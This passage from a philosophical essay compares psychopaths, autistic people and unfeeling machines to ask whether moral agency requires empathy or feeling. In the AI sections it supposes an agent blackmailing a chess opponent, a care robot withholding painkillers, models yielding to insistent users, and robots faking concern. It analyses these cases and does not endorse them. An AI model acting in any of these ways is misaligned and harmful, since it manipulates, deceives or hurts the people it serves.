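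Levy replies that the new task instead tests whether prisoners can judge what most people would say, which an anthropologist can do for a society whose morality she rejects. Telling them how many misdeeds were of each kind also made the task easier. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers, and that prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse.

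Levy is right that someone could pass this test without believing that hitting people is wrong. But Blair's conclusion is still doubtful. If Blair's patients were trying to impress the hospital, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed, and they may have known the difference all along.

### Where the evidence stands

Later findings are mixed. Levy describes a partial replication in which young offenders with high psychopathy scores could distinguish the two kinds of wrong, but not reliably by considering whether an authority might permit the act. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 men how strongly they supported five kinds of moral concern. Men with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but about as much to loyalty, purity and respect for authority. This fits the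 idea that psychopathy weakens one part of morality and leaves others mostly intact.

In another experiment, psychopaths looked at pictures, some of which showed a moral violation such as one person attacking another. Like the other participants, they correctly identified the pictures that showed violations, but their brain areas associated with emotion did not respond in the same way. Bollard (2013) infers in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* that the psychopaths understood the pictures but did not react to them emotionally.

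Psychologists have also used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Some studies found that psychopaths were more willing to accept the harm, and others found no difference. The results may conflict because a total psychopathy score hides differences between traits. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four components of psychopathy were related to people's decisions in contrasting ways. Another explanation, proposed in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, is that these dilemmas test abstract principles and so miss what is unusual about how psychopaths judge acts that distress people.

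It is also unclear whether psychopaths fail to understand other people's standards or have different standards themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a recent review, describes a study that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is linked to both. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports wider abnormalities in young offenders than researchers have found in adults with psychopathic traits. The adults may have matured or learned to give better answers.

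Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have taken the mixed findings to show that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge and behave immorally anyway. That conclusion goes a little too far, given the differences over harm and fairness, but it fits the evidence better than the claim that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. Whether their knowledge amounts to *moral judgement* is partly a philosophical question. Prinz would say that someone who classifies theft as wrong but feels nothing against it has not judged it wrong. The philosopher Adina Roskies, whom Wonderly discusses, thinks that psychopaths' moral concepts may be impaired but are still moral concepts.

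### Kennett's comparison

Even if psychopaths are amoral, their lack of empathy may not be the reason. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that it is not, by comparing them with autistic people:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy and are amoral.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people nevertheless have a conscience and care about doing what is right.
4. So a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths are amoral.
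5. What autistic people have and psychopaths lack is reverence for reason, meaning a concern to act as reason requires.

Kennett calls this concern the core moral motive and thinks that it supports Kant against Hume. (She discusses only autistic people whom the literature calls "high-functioning".)

One of Kennett's examples is Temple Grandin, an autistic woman who told the neurologist Oliver Sacks how she understood other people. Grandin stored memories of how people had behaved, replayed them like videotapes, and used them to predict what others would do. Kennett stresses that this method relies on the intellect and doesn't require simulating other people's emotions. Another example is the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who was once with a person sobbing from grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but had to work out what, and eventually realised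 that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees in this a concern to do the right thing, whatever it might turn out to be. Trying to find out how to comfort someone does not seem fetishistic, although Michael Smith would call that concern a fetish.

Kennett thinks psychopaths, by contrast, are bad at responding to reasons of every kind. One psychopath was on his way to a party when he decided to buy beer and found he had left his wallet at home. Rather than walk back for it, he robbed a petrol station and seriously injured the attendant. This was wrong, and it was also against his own interests. Wonderly reports that, on Kennett's account, a psychopath may plan to become a professional athlete and switch to medicine the same day, without doing anything to prepare for either.

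A weakness of this explanation is that, as Wonderly notes, psychopaths' moral failings seem far worse than their general irrationality. If their irrationality made them amoral, we would expect the two failings to be about equally severe. Some psychopaths also plan well enough to hold down good jobs. Kennett could answer that she means more by reverence for reason than skill at getting what one wants, since a person can be excellent at choosing means and never ask whether her desires give her good reasons to act. This answer is reasonable, but it makes it harder to test whether psychopaths lack reverence for reason without pointing to their immoral behaviour.

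Kennett also thinks that duty requires some feeling. She notes that Kant treats moral feeling as a condition of being receptive to duty, and suggests that psychopaths may lack the displeasure that other people feel when their thoughts conflict. She therefore rejects empathy as the basis of morality but still gives feeling a role in it.

### Different failures of empathy

Bollard rejects the second step of Kennett's argument on the grounds that autistic people typically have trouble with cognitive empathy and psychopaths with affective empathy. Blair (2005) reached a similar conclusion in a review, though he found the evidence on emotional empathy in autism less clear.

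Some of Bollard's evidence comes from an experiment in which parents played with their children and pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice the distress. But when it was obvious enough for them to notice, they reacted emotionally and comforted their parents as often as the other children did. In another study, autistic adults had difficulty inferring what people in photographs were feeling. Once the experimenters told them, their emotional reactions were as strong as other people's.

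Psychopaths showed the reverse pattern. In a test of story comprehension, 25 psychopaths were as good as 25 other people at inferring what the characters were thinking. But psychopaths' bodies respond unusually weakly to signs of distress in other people's faces and voices. Asked whether he felt bad about hurting people, one psychopath said that he sometimes did, but mostly it was like squashing a bug.

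Bollard's evidence seriously weakens Kennett's argument. If autistic people share others' distress once they know about it, their conscientiousness cannot show that morality needs no affective empathy. But this doesn't show that affective empathy makes them conscientious, because autistic people and psychopaths differ in many other ways, and psychopaths lack much more than empathy. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* also separates kinds of empathy, and uses the distinction to explain how many autistic people could be morally accountable when psychopaths are not.

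Bollard also doubts that Kennett's examples show people acting from duty. Grandin may replay her memories mainly to make the world less bewildering. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, to behave as people normally do when someone cries, or, moved by the tears, to comfort the person. Kant would give moral worth only to the first motive, but the outward behaviour fits all three. Kant raised the same problem about the philanthropist, and it applies to any nurse who helps a patient.

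Bollard agrees with Kant that a moral agent must feel bound by a principle, but she thinks affective empathy can help the agent see that a principle applies. Kant's borrower knows that a false promise is questionable before he tests his maxim. In the same way, we have to notice that another person's need calls for a moral decision before we can ask what duty requires. According to Bollard, affective empathy is one way of noticing this, and a psychopath who lacks it never becomes aware of what morality demands of him.

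That last claim is hard to reconcile with her own evidence. Psychopaths can work out what their victims feel, and they correctly picked out the pictures of moral violations. The man who spoke of squashing bugs presumably knew that his victims were frightened. He had no sense that their fear mattered, but sharing their fear may not be the only way to have that sense. Grandin's case raises a similar doubt, because Bollard describes her as working out other people's feelings by thinking, and responding emotionally only afterwards. On this account, she recognizes that someone needs help by thinking, and the feeling may then make her more willing to give it.

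### Several routes to moral concern

The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and the psychologist Uta Frith present the problem as a paradox. According to a view attributed to Hume, empathy is the only source of morality, so people with no empathy should have no morality. But autistic people seem to lack empathy and still have a sense of morality. At least one of these claims must be false. Kennett rejects the view attributed to Hume, and Bollard rejects the claim that autistic people lack empathy.

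Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, describes another response, from Victoria McGeer, who thinks that moral concern depends on feeling but that the feeling need not be empathy. Many autistic people have a strong desire for order, which may lead them to care about rules and whether others follow them. McGeer speculates that morality can grow from several kinds of concern: compassion for others, concern about one's place in the social order, and concern about one's place in the universe. Someone with little compassion might therefore still come to hate unfairness because it upsets an order she values.

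McGeer's account explains more than one based on compassion alone, since people care about fairness even when nobody is visibly suffering. But a desire for order is not enough for moral concern, because a clerk who loves a tidy filing system may feel equally strongly about a tidy system for deporting people. McGeer needs to say which kinds of order matter morally, and a Kantian could answer that we determine this by reason. The Kantian would then have to admit that a love of order may be what interests some people in reasoning about the question.

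Slote tries to defend his view that morality rests on empathy by denying that autism is a counterexample. In the passage Driver quotes, he says that some autistic people may be capable of empathy even if they miss social cues, and that many have a remarkable emotional connection with animals. He adds that Kennett's examples seem to him to show a wish to fit in or please others rather than genuine moral motivation.

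The first part of Slote's reply fits Bollard's evidence, but the second part is weaker. Sinclair may have acted from a wish to fit in, but Slote gives no reason to prefer this explanation to the others. Most people want to fit in to some extent, and we don't usually conclude from this that they have no moral motives.

Driver thinks sentimentalists have a better answer. They need only hold that a moral agent cares about what is good, and caring need not involve sharing other people's feelings. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to limit her empathy to avoid being overwhelmed, but she still cares about saving people. Driver also thinks a moral agent must be able to reflect on what she cares about and approve or correct it. An autistic person can do this and can care about caring properly, even if she has trouble finding out what others want. Driver therefore counts her as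 a moral agent without abandoning Hume's view that our basic motives are desires, not products of reason.

On this version of sentimentalism, caring about doing the right thing is enough, even for someone with no close relationships. Driver's view is therefore close to Kennett's, though they still disagree about whether reason alone can produce this concern. The behaviour of autistic people cannot settle that disagreement, since both accounts predict that they will be conscientious.

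Dineen (2018), in *Kant, emotion and autism*, thinks that Kant's theory still has an advantage in moral education. Dineen's example is Anne, an autistic girl who is afraid of music and dancing. On the morning of a class party, she breaks the CD, and her classmates are upset. Anne may feel sorry for them, but she cannot understand why they are disappointed or what would help. If being good requires the right feelings at the right time, she may never manage it, but if it mainly requires acting on principles she can accept, she can learn to ask what the others want and to leave their things alone. Dineen therefore warns Kantians against making emotion an essential part of virtue. The example shows that a moral theory can be too demanding when it requires a person's feelings to fit the situation. It does not show that Anne could do without feelings, since Dineen supposes that she has plenty of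 them.

### The double empathy problem

Almost everyone in this debate assumes that autistic people have at least some deficit in empathy. An autistic author disputes this in the Critical Neurodiversity post *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* ("neurotypical" roughly means not autistic), arguing that the evidence for an empathy deficit is shaky and rests on prejudice against disabled people. The post replies to writers such as Deborah Barnbaum, who argued that autistic people are not part of the moral community.

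The post relies on what the autistic sociologist Damian Milton calls the double empathy problem. When an autistic person and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, since each finds the other hard to read. Psychologists have usually recorded only the autistic person's difficulty. The post cites later studies in which autistic people got on better with other autistic people than non-autistic people did with them. If the problem lay entirely in autistic people, they should have as much trouble with one another as with everyone else.

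This suggests another way to read some of the standard examples. When Sacks arrived after a long journey, Grandin did not notice that he was tired and thirsty, and offered him nothing to drink. Bollard treats this as a sign of impaired cognitive empathy, and it may be one. But a non-autistic host could just as easily fail to notice that the lighting or noise in her house was painful to an autistic guest, and nobody would say her empathy was impaired. The same doubt applies to the photographs that autistic adults found hard to interpret, if the people in them were not autistic.

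The author concludes that if moral agency requires empathy, there is also a double *moral agency* problem. Non-autistic people would be limited as moral agents in their dealings with autistic people, and vice versa. Non-autistic people may even be more limited, because society rarely requires the majority to think about the minority's needs. The author cites as evidence the sympathy that parents sometimes receive after killing an autistic child.

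The argument is good against anyone who denies that autistic people are moral agents because they misread others. By that standard, most people would fail to be moral agents whenever they dealt with someone very unlike themselves. It seems better to say that people who misread others are moral agents who lack information, and who may be to blame if they made no effort to get it. The argument does not show that autistic people never have difficulty with cognitive empathy, but the post's point requires only that the difficulty depends partly on who is trying to understand whom.

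### AI agents as psychopaths

Journalists have compared AI systems with psychopaths, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has called robots without emotions "psychopathic". Nerantzi finds that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but can still work out how to achieve their goals. Both can also imitate the missing emotions. A customer-service chatbot can detect that a caller is angry and reply soothingly, much as a manipulative person might.

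Nerantzi has in mind "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but live fairly orderly lives and often succeed in business. She compares them with an AI agent that takes whatever action best serves its goal. For example, an agent whose only goal is to win at chess may blackmail its opponent.

She also limits the analogy. Psychopaths are conscious and can suffer. They could in principle have moral emotions, and something has gone wrong if they don't. AI agents lack moral emotions because they apparently lack feelings altogether.

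Most of the evidence about psychopaths' moral judgement comes from prisoners and hospital patients, who may be quite unlike the calm executives that Nerantzi describes. Psychopaths also want things for themselves, whereas the care robot would leave the woman on the floor only if its rules or goals required it. Nerantzi calls both kinds of agent self-interested, but a machine that pursues its users' goals is selfish only if its users are selfish.

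The comparison is more useful for thinking about responsibility. Nerantzi contrasts what she calls the Denial Thesis and the Acceptance Thesis. Supporters of the Denial Thesis hold that an agent without moral emotions cannot properly respond to moral reasons and is therefore not responsible. They often draw on P. F. Strawson's idea that to blame someone is to expose him to attitudes such as resentment, which would be unfair if he could not understand what he had done wrong. Gary Watson, whom Wonderly discusses, adds that expressing resentment communicates a moral demand, which a psychopath can understand only as a threat.

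Supporters of the Acceptance Thesis often follow T. M. Scanlon. On his view, someone who understands that his action will injure me, and judges that this is no reason against it, has made an objectionable judgement about me. I can hold that judgement against him even if he cannot see why he is wrong. Many people will find this plausible for the man who robbed the petrol station. Levy takes a middle position, arguing that psychopaths deserve much less blame because they do not fully understand what it is to be a person, and so cannot intend the kind of harm that only persons can suffer.

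The law holds psychopaths responsible for their crimes, but few writers think that AI systems could be responsible for anything. Nerantzi argues that anyone who excuses AI agents because they lack moral emotions has a reason to excuse psychopaths too, so someone who blames psychopaths needs a different reason to excuse AI agents. This is right, but there are other reasons to excuse a care robot. The psychopath is conscious and makes up his own mind, and it is doubtful that the robot is conscious or makes up its own mind. Nerantzi accepts that differences of this kind could justify treating them differently.

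On Scanlon's view, whether the care robot is blameworthy for rolling past the woman depends on whether it judged that her pain was no reason to stop or merely failed to classify her as injured. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has not judged that the fire is unimportant. But if a robot could make such judgements, its lack of empathy would not excuse it on Scanlon's view. By similar reasoning, a supporter of his view could give credit to an unfeeling robot that judged the woman's pain to be a reason to stop and acted on it.

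### Why no human case matches the robot

All the people in these studies are conscious and have feelings. Psychopaths enjoy themselves, get bored and lose their tempers. One convicted rapist said he did not really understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant. His understanding was seriously lacking, but he could still compare their fear, however badly, with his own. Autistic people are even less like the robot, since another person's suffering may deeply upset them.

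The studies also don't separate duty from feeling, so they don't show what an agent would do if it recognised a duty and felt nothing. An autistic woman who keeps a promise because breaking it would be wrong may also feel uneasy at the thought of breaking it, and Kant would expect her to feel respect for the moral law. A psychopath who breaks a promise without unease may do so because he lacks empathy, fear or the patience to think ahead.

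A patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot comes somewhat closer. After surgery for a brain tumour, Elliot became emotionally numb and had great trouble making trivial decisions, such as when to see a doctor. Damasio thought that Elliot's cold reasoning left him unable to give different options different values. If so, a *human being* who lost all feeling might be unable to act from duty because he couldn't decide on anything. But this may be a fact about how human brains are built. A chess program gives different values to different moves without feeling anything, so an emotionless machine need not have Elliot's difficulty.

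The human evidence is more useful on the narrower question of what the care robot's ability to recognise pain shows about its morality. Psychopaths can know what other people feel and not care, so the robot earns no moral credit merely for recognising that the woman is in pain. But having to infer her pain from the angle of her leg doesn't count against the robot either, since Grandin and Sinclair show that people can be concerned for someone even when they have to work out what she needs by patient thought.

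## Whether a machine without feeling could act for moral reasons

Like Grandin and Sinclair, the care robot can work out what another person needs. Philosophers who write about machines disagree about what else it would need in order to help the woman on the floor for a moral reason.

### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set the least demanding conditions for moral agency. In 2004 they argued for a "mind-less morality", in which a machine can be a moral agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptive (it changes how it responds as it learns). It does not need beliefs or feelings. The care robot would probably qualify if it learned from experience which patients were likely to fall.

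One objection is that nobody could hold such a machine responsible. Floridi and Sanders answer that an agent can be the source of something good or evil without being responsible for it, because responsibility also requires the right intentions. Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, accepts the distinction but doubts the example, because Oedipus presumably was capable of being responsible for what he did.

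Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that a tornado also operates without human help, and Semler that a patch of ice can injure a pedestrian without doing anything wrong. Neither example quite refutes Floridi and Sanders, since tornadoes and ice do not learn. A spam filter, however, reacts to incoming mail, sorts it overnight without anyone asking, and learns when its owner corrects it. If it deletes a job offer, it causes real harm, but nobody thinks it has wronged the applicant. Semler would say that the filter only behaves, and that acting requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.

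The philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit, explicit and full ethical agents. An implicit agent, such as a cash machine, has ethical constraints built into its design. An explicit agent can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them. A full agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz thinks any explicit ethical agent would have to be a full one, because recognising ethical problems and responding adequately to them requires sentience. Semler thinks an explicit agent, as Moor defines it, is a moral agent only if it has mental states, but she does not think these have to be conscious.

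### Rules and reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser went further than Floridi and Sanders by requiring that a machine act for the right reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, reports their argument that nobody can program moral deliberation because morality cannot be reduced to a set of rules. They also suggest that moral judgement may require a felt quality. In a later paper with Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue more directly that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

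Véliz illustrates the problem with a programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer and tells it never to make them cry. The robot will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but "do not make people cry" is still only a rough substitute for what she cares about, and it will fail again in some case she has not thought of.

This is a good argument against a machine that works through a list of duties, such as the one the Andersons built. It is weaker against a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Engineers train such a model on a huge amount of text, and no programmer writes rules for when it is acceptable to make a child cry. Most parents could not state those rules either. Semler also points out that if the problem is that morality is hard to reduce to rules, it concerns how engineers program machines and has nothing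 to do with consciousness.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz thinks moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the vulnerable, and insult and betray people, all without feeling guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms are a limited kind of moral zombie because they make some of the decisions people make, such as whom to hire.

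Véliz argues that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents:

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone, and must care about this.
2. Nobody can understand harm without knowing from experience what pain is like.
3. Nobody can care about or value anything without feeling.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

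In support of the second and third steps, Véliz describes sentience as an "internal moral lab". When we consider injuring someone, we may remember physical pain and flinch, which helps to stop us. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it does not know what aching arms feel like. Véliz concludes that the person's struggle is not a reason for the robot, which is only carrying out an instruction.

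She does not think we must have felt a particular kind of pain to sympathise with someone who has it, since a man can want to relieve a woman's labour pains. She also does not think sentience is enough for moral agency, since psychopaths are sentient. She adds that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be, which suggests that feeling less makes it harder to care about others. Kant suspects something similar about his cold man, but does not think it deprives the man's acts of moral worth.

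Véliz also has a practical reason for denying that algorithms are moral agents. She fears that if we blame algorithms, we will let off the people who design and use them. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive and nearly worthless American colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It would be outrageous if the colleges could escape blame by saying that the algorithm did it. But this does not show that the algorithm is not a moral agent, since a manager who orders a salesman to cheat pensioners is not excused because the salesman is a moral agent.

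### Semler's unfeeling agent

Semler imagines building a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires except consciousness. She thinks this is possible in principle and considers four capacities in turn.

To act for moral reasons, a robot must be able to act, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Some mental states are unfelt. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. But it doesn't follow that a being that never felt anything could have desires, because unfelt desires may be possible only in a being that has some feelings.

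The robot must also have moral concepts. Semler distinguishes between the concept of pain we get by feeling it ourselves and the concept we apply to other people. An unfeeling robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that we cannot fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares a robot that lacks them to a blind person whose device tells her the colour of everything she touches. She would miss the connection between colours and moods. Semler replies that it would be strange to deny that the blind person has the concept of red, and that she could also learn that blue calms people.

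Third, the robot must respond to moral reasons. It has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against what it might do, and act differently if they change. For instance, a robot dividing money between two people should reconsider when it learns that one has stolen from the other.

Finally, the machine must understand why things are right or wrong. Semler borrows an account of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why it is wrong to tie confused patients to their beds can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about locking them in their rooms. None of this obviously requires feeling. Semler admits that her view is partly speculative, because nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks that anyone who insists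 on consciousness now has to explain what it adds.

### Acting wrongly and being responsible

An unfeeling robot could be one kind of moral agent without being another. Semler calls a being a *deontic* moral agent if it can act rightly or wrongly, and a *responsible* moral agent if we can also hold it accountable. A deontic agent needs only to act intentionally and have moral concepts, while a responsible agent must also have moral understanding and be responsive to moral reasons.

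This fits how we talk about children. If a small girl punches a classmate, we say that she did something wrong, and we do not mean merely that it would have been wrong for an adult. But we don't hold her fully responsible. Semler also gives the example of Lennie in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, who has a cognitive impairment. Lennie kills animals and later a woman without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done wrong.

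Semler's standard for responsibility may be too high. She denies that Huckleberry Finn is responsible for helping Jim, and so that he deserves praise for it, because his moral understanding is not developed enough. But Huck misunderstands morality largely because adults taught him that people could be property. Many of those adults believed it too, and it would be surprising if that belief meant they were not responsible for anything they did to slaves.

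Her distinction explains what people mean by a "responsibility gap". If a giraffe were in charge of a bank's security and money disappeared, the giraffe would have done nothing wrong, though the manager who put it there would have. But if a care robot that was a deontic but not a responsible agent refused painkillers to a patient it disliked looking after, the refusal would be wrong, and there might be nobody responsible for it. The managers who put the robot in charge of the medicine could still be responsible for that decision, so Véliz need not worry that they would automatically escape blame.

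### What experience of pain might add

Véliz and Semler agree that a moral agent must understand moral reasons and respond to them, and neither thinks the algorithms she discusses do this adequately. They disagree about a being that did everything a moral agent does without feeling anything.

Véliz imagines a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason when it steps back. Semler can say that it is, provided it wants her pain to stop and believes that stepping back will stop it. This answer is more plausible if the zombie also checks whether her foot is swollen, and would not have moved if she had only been rehearsing a play. Its behaviour would then clearly depend on her pain and not just on her words.

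Véliz can still say that the zombie, like the need robot, has the woman's welfare as an end but does not care about her. The disagreement is then partly about which kind of caring a moral reason requires. Véliz appeals to Hume's view that beliefs cannot move us without passions. But as Semler notes, many philosophers who follow Hume now define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, not by any feeling. Hume himself thought that some passions are so calm that we know them mainly by their effects. So a person can accept that beliefs move us only with the help of desires and still reject Véliz's third step.

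Her second step, about understanding harm, is harder to dismiss. Semler argues that we understand much suffering that we have never experienced. Someone who has felt only ordinary sadness can learn what depression does to people, and their own sadness may even mislead them about it. We know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we have no idea what being an octopus is like. But everyone in these examples has suffered in some way, and Véliz's argument requires only that.

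If some experience of pain is necessary for acting for moral reasons, this is probably because it shows us why pain is bad. A person who has burned her hand doesn't need this explained. A machine without feeling could learn by observation when people are in pain and how they behave, but to learn why pain is bad, it would have to rely on what we tell it and on evidence such as people begging for pain to stop. People also beg for things that harm them, so if we had misled the machine about pain, it might have trouble discovering the mistake.

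This is a real disadvantage, but it seems only to make the machine's moral knowledge less secure, not to show that it has none. Most of us know that lead is poisonous only because other people have told us. A plumber who replaces a lead pipe because lead is poisonous still acts for a good reason. Véliz would answer that the plumber at least knows what it is like to be ill. But he may not need to draw on this knowledge when he replaces the pipe.

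Véliz has a stronger case on punishment. She points out that locking a robot in a cell does not punish it if it does not value its freedom. Semler accepts that praising such a robot to make it happy would also be out of place. She concedes that people who base responsibility on emotions, as Strawson does, will not accept her argument, and her thesis adds that unfeeling agents could not play some roles in the moral community. Even so, an unfeeling robot might help the woman on the floor because she is in pain, and it might be right to say so even if thanking it were pointless.

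### Appearing to care

In 2010, Mark Coeckelbergh suggested that engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots, which would learn to appear fully moral and to appear to have emotions. He thought that the robots of the time had no feelings or mental states, and doubted that we could ever establish whether a robot had any. But he argued that building quasi-moral robots would be less objectionable than it sounds because human morality relies on appearances too. Nobody can directly observe another person's feelings, so a patient who trusts the night nurse, for example, is going by her face, her voice and what she does.

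However, a convincing appearance of concern is also what a confidence trickster needs. Suppose the patient finds out the nurse practises her sympathetic look in the mirror because she hopes he will leave her his house. He will stop trusting her, even though her look is as convincing as ever. We have to go by appearances, but we care about them mostly as signs of something else, and they are poor signs if someone can produce them whenever it suits them.

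Machines do not have to be very convincing to have this effect. DeBaets describes Kismet, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that spoke only gibberish but cowered and whimpered when someone shouted at it. She also reports that people pity robots that look like teddy bears, whether or not anything inside the robots justifies it. She recognises that people will wonder whether a robot's empathy is real or only meant to produce a desired result.

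What she calls "empathy in action" is meant to be more than a display. A moral agent must recognise that others have thoughts and needs of their own, understand what could harm them, and treat them as mattering. It might detect distress from a person's posture or tone of voice, and it must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack before it rushes in to help. DeBaets does not require consciousness, because she thinks decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them. On her account, therefore, the care robot might have the empathy that moral agency requires even though it has no affective empathy. (She does say that emotion is necessary for machine morality, but she can hardly mean felt emotion.)

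A trickster can also recognise people's needs and know what would harm them. If DeBaets's account rules him out, it is because he does not treat his victims as mattering, or because he is not oriented toward the good, which she also requires of a moral agent. This seems to be the right way to distinguish him from a moral agent. A nurse who wept with her patients and then stole from them would still be dangerous. A robot that reliably aimed at its patients' good would not be dangerous in this way even if it felt nothing, though it would deceive them if it claimed to share their fear.

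In 2014 DeBaets thought that no machine came close to combining all four of her requirements, but that each already existed in a simple form. Her requirement of a body looks less important now that so many people talk to chatbots. A chatbot has no body in the ordinary sense, but it can still affect a patient by telling a nurse to give the wrong drug.

### What a trained model responds to

Véliz wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that we can only program it. This is no longer true in the ordinary sense of "persuade". If a user tells a language model that its advice overlooks a patient's allergy, the model will usually change its advice. That change alone does not show that the model responds to reasons, because it may also give way to a bad argument or to a user who simply insists.

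Semler examined such models in her thesis of January 2025, relying largely on studies of systems from the previous few years. She concluded that they were not agents because they lacked beliefs, desires and intentions. She argued, among other things, that attributing these states to the systems does not help explain what they do. This argument can go out of date quickly, because attributing desires to a system may become more useful as its behaviour becomes more complicated.

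Semler also argued that even if the models were agents, they would not act for moral reasons. Part of her case is that engineers train the models to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly. ChatGPT refuses to make sexist remarks, but it would have made them if the raters had liked them. Semler compares it to a man who avoids telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is a reason but not a moral one.

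The comparison assumes that the model now responds to the same thing that trained it, which may not be true. A child can come to value honesty for its own sake, whatever her parents' motive for teaching it. Similarly, training on ratings might produce a model that predicts what raters would like, or one that responds to the sexism itself. Semler argues more convincingly that children learn to reflect critically on the principles they grew up with, and she saw no sign that this kind of training gave models the same ability. She was describing the systems of the time, and later ones could differ.

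She also distinguishes classifying a wrong from noticing one. A chatbot may correctly classify breaking a promise as a moral matter and shaking hands with the left hand as a conventional one, which is roughly the task Turiel gave children. It might still miss a broken promise that comes up in a conversation about something else. To be sensitive to moral considerations, it would have to notice them whatever it was doing, for example when a user asking for help with code mentioned that he planned to break into a website. Semler grants that chatbots already did this to some extent.

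Several of the studies she discusses tested models' moral verdicts. Delphi, a system from 2022 that learned from people's moral judgements, did better on moral tests than general language models but was biased and inconsistent. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft gave four language models the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to measure moral development. Each model read a dilemma, decided what should be done, rated a list of considerations and chose the four most important. The researchers put GPT-4 at about the level of graduate students and the other three at about that of an average adult.

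Semler was not impressed by the models' scores, because their training text probably contained many examples of the highest-scoring answers and the researchers' new dilemmas resembled well-known ones. She adds that a model can give good reasons that did not lead to its verdict. A more revealing test would change one morally relevant fact in a dilemma, such as whether the patient has consented, and then restore that fact and change only the wording. A model that follows moral reasons should change its verdict when the fact changes and keep its original verdict when only the wording does. The score would still not show whether the model feels anything, because a moral zombie would also get a perfect score and people's verdicts also shift with wording.

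In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and other researchers found that people rated ChatGPT's answers to moral scenarios as better than answers by human beings. An earlier study found that ChatGPT did well on tests of emotional awareness. We can't tell from either result whether ChatGPT has feelings. A good writer of condolence cards can write a moving message while feeling nothing, and high ratings are especially weak evidence of feeling in a system that engineers have trained to produce what people rate highly.

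Suppose researchers looked inside a model and found a pattern of activity that occurred whenever a user described being frightened, and that strengthening it made the model's replies gentler. This would be good evidence that the model represents fear and that the representation affects what it does. But representing fear is different from feeling it. A nurse who reads "terrified of needles" in a patient's notes represents his terror without being terrified. A functionalist would ask whether the pattern also played the rest of fear's role, for instance when something threatened the model itself. Schönecker would deny that even playing the whole role was enough for the model to feel fear.

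Such evidence could be more useful for identifying the model's reasons. If the care robot ran on a language model, researchers might find out whether it called the nurse because it represented the woman as in pain or because it predicted that people would approve. The first reason would put it closer to the need robot and the second closer to Semler's man with the sexist joke, though neither finding would settle whether the robot felt anything.
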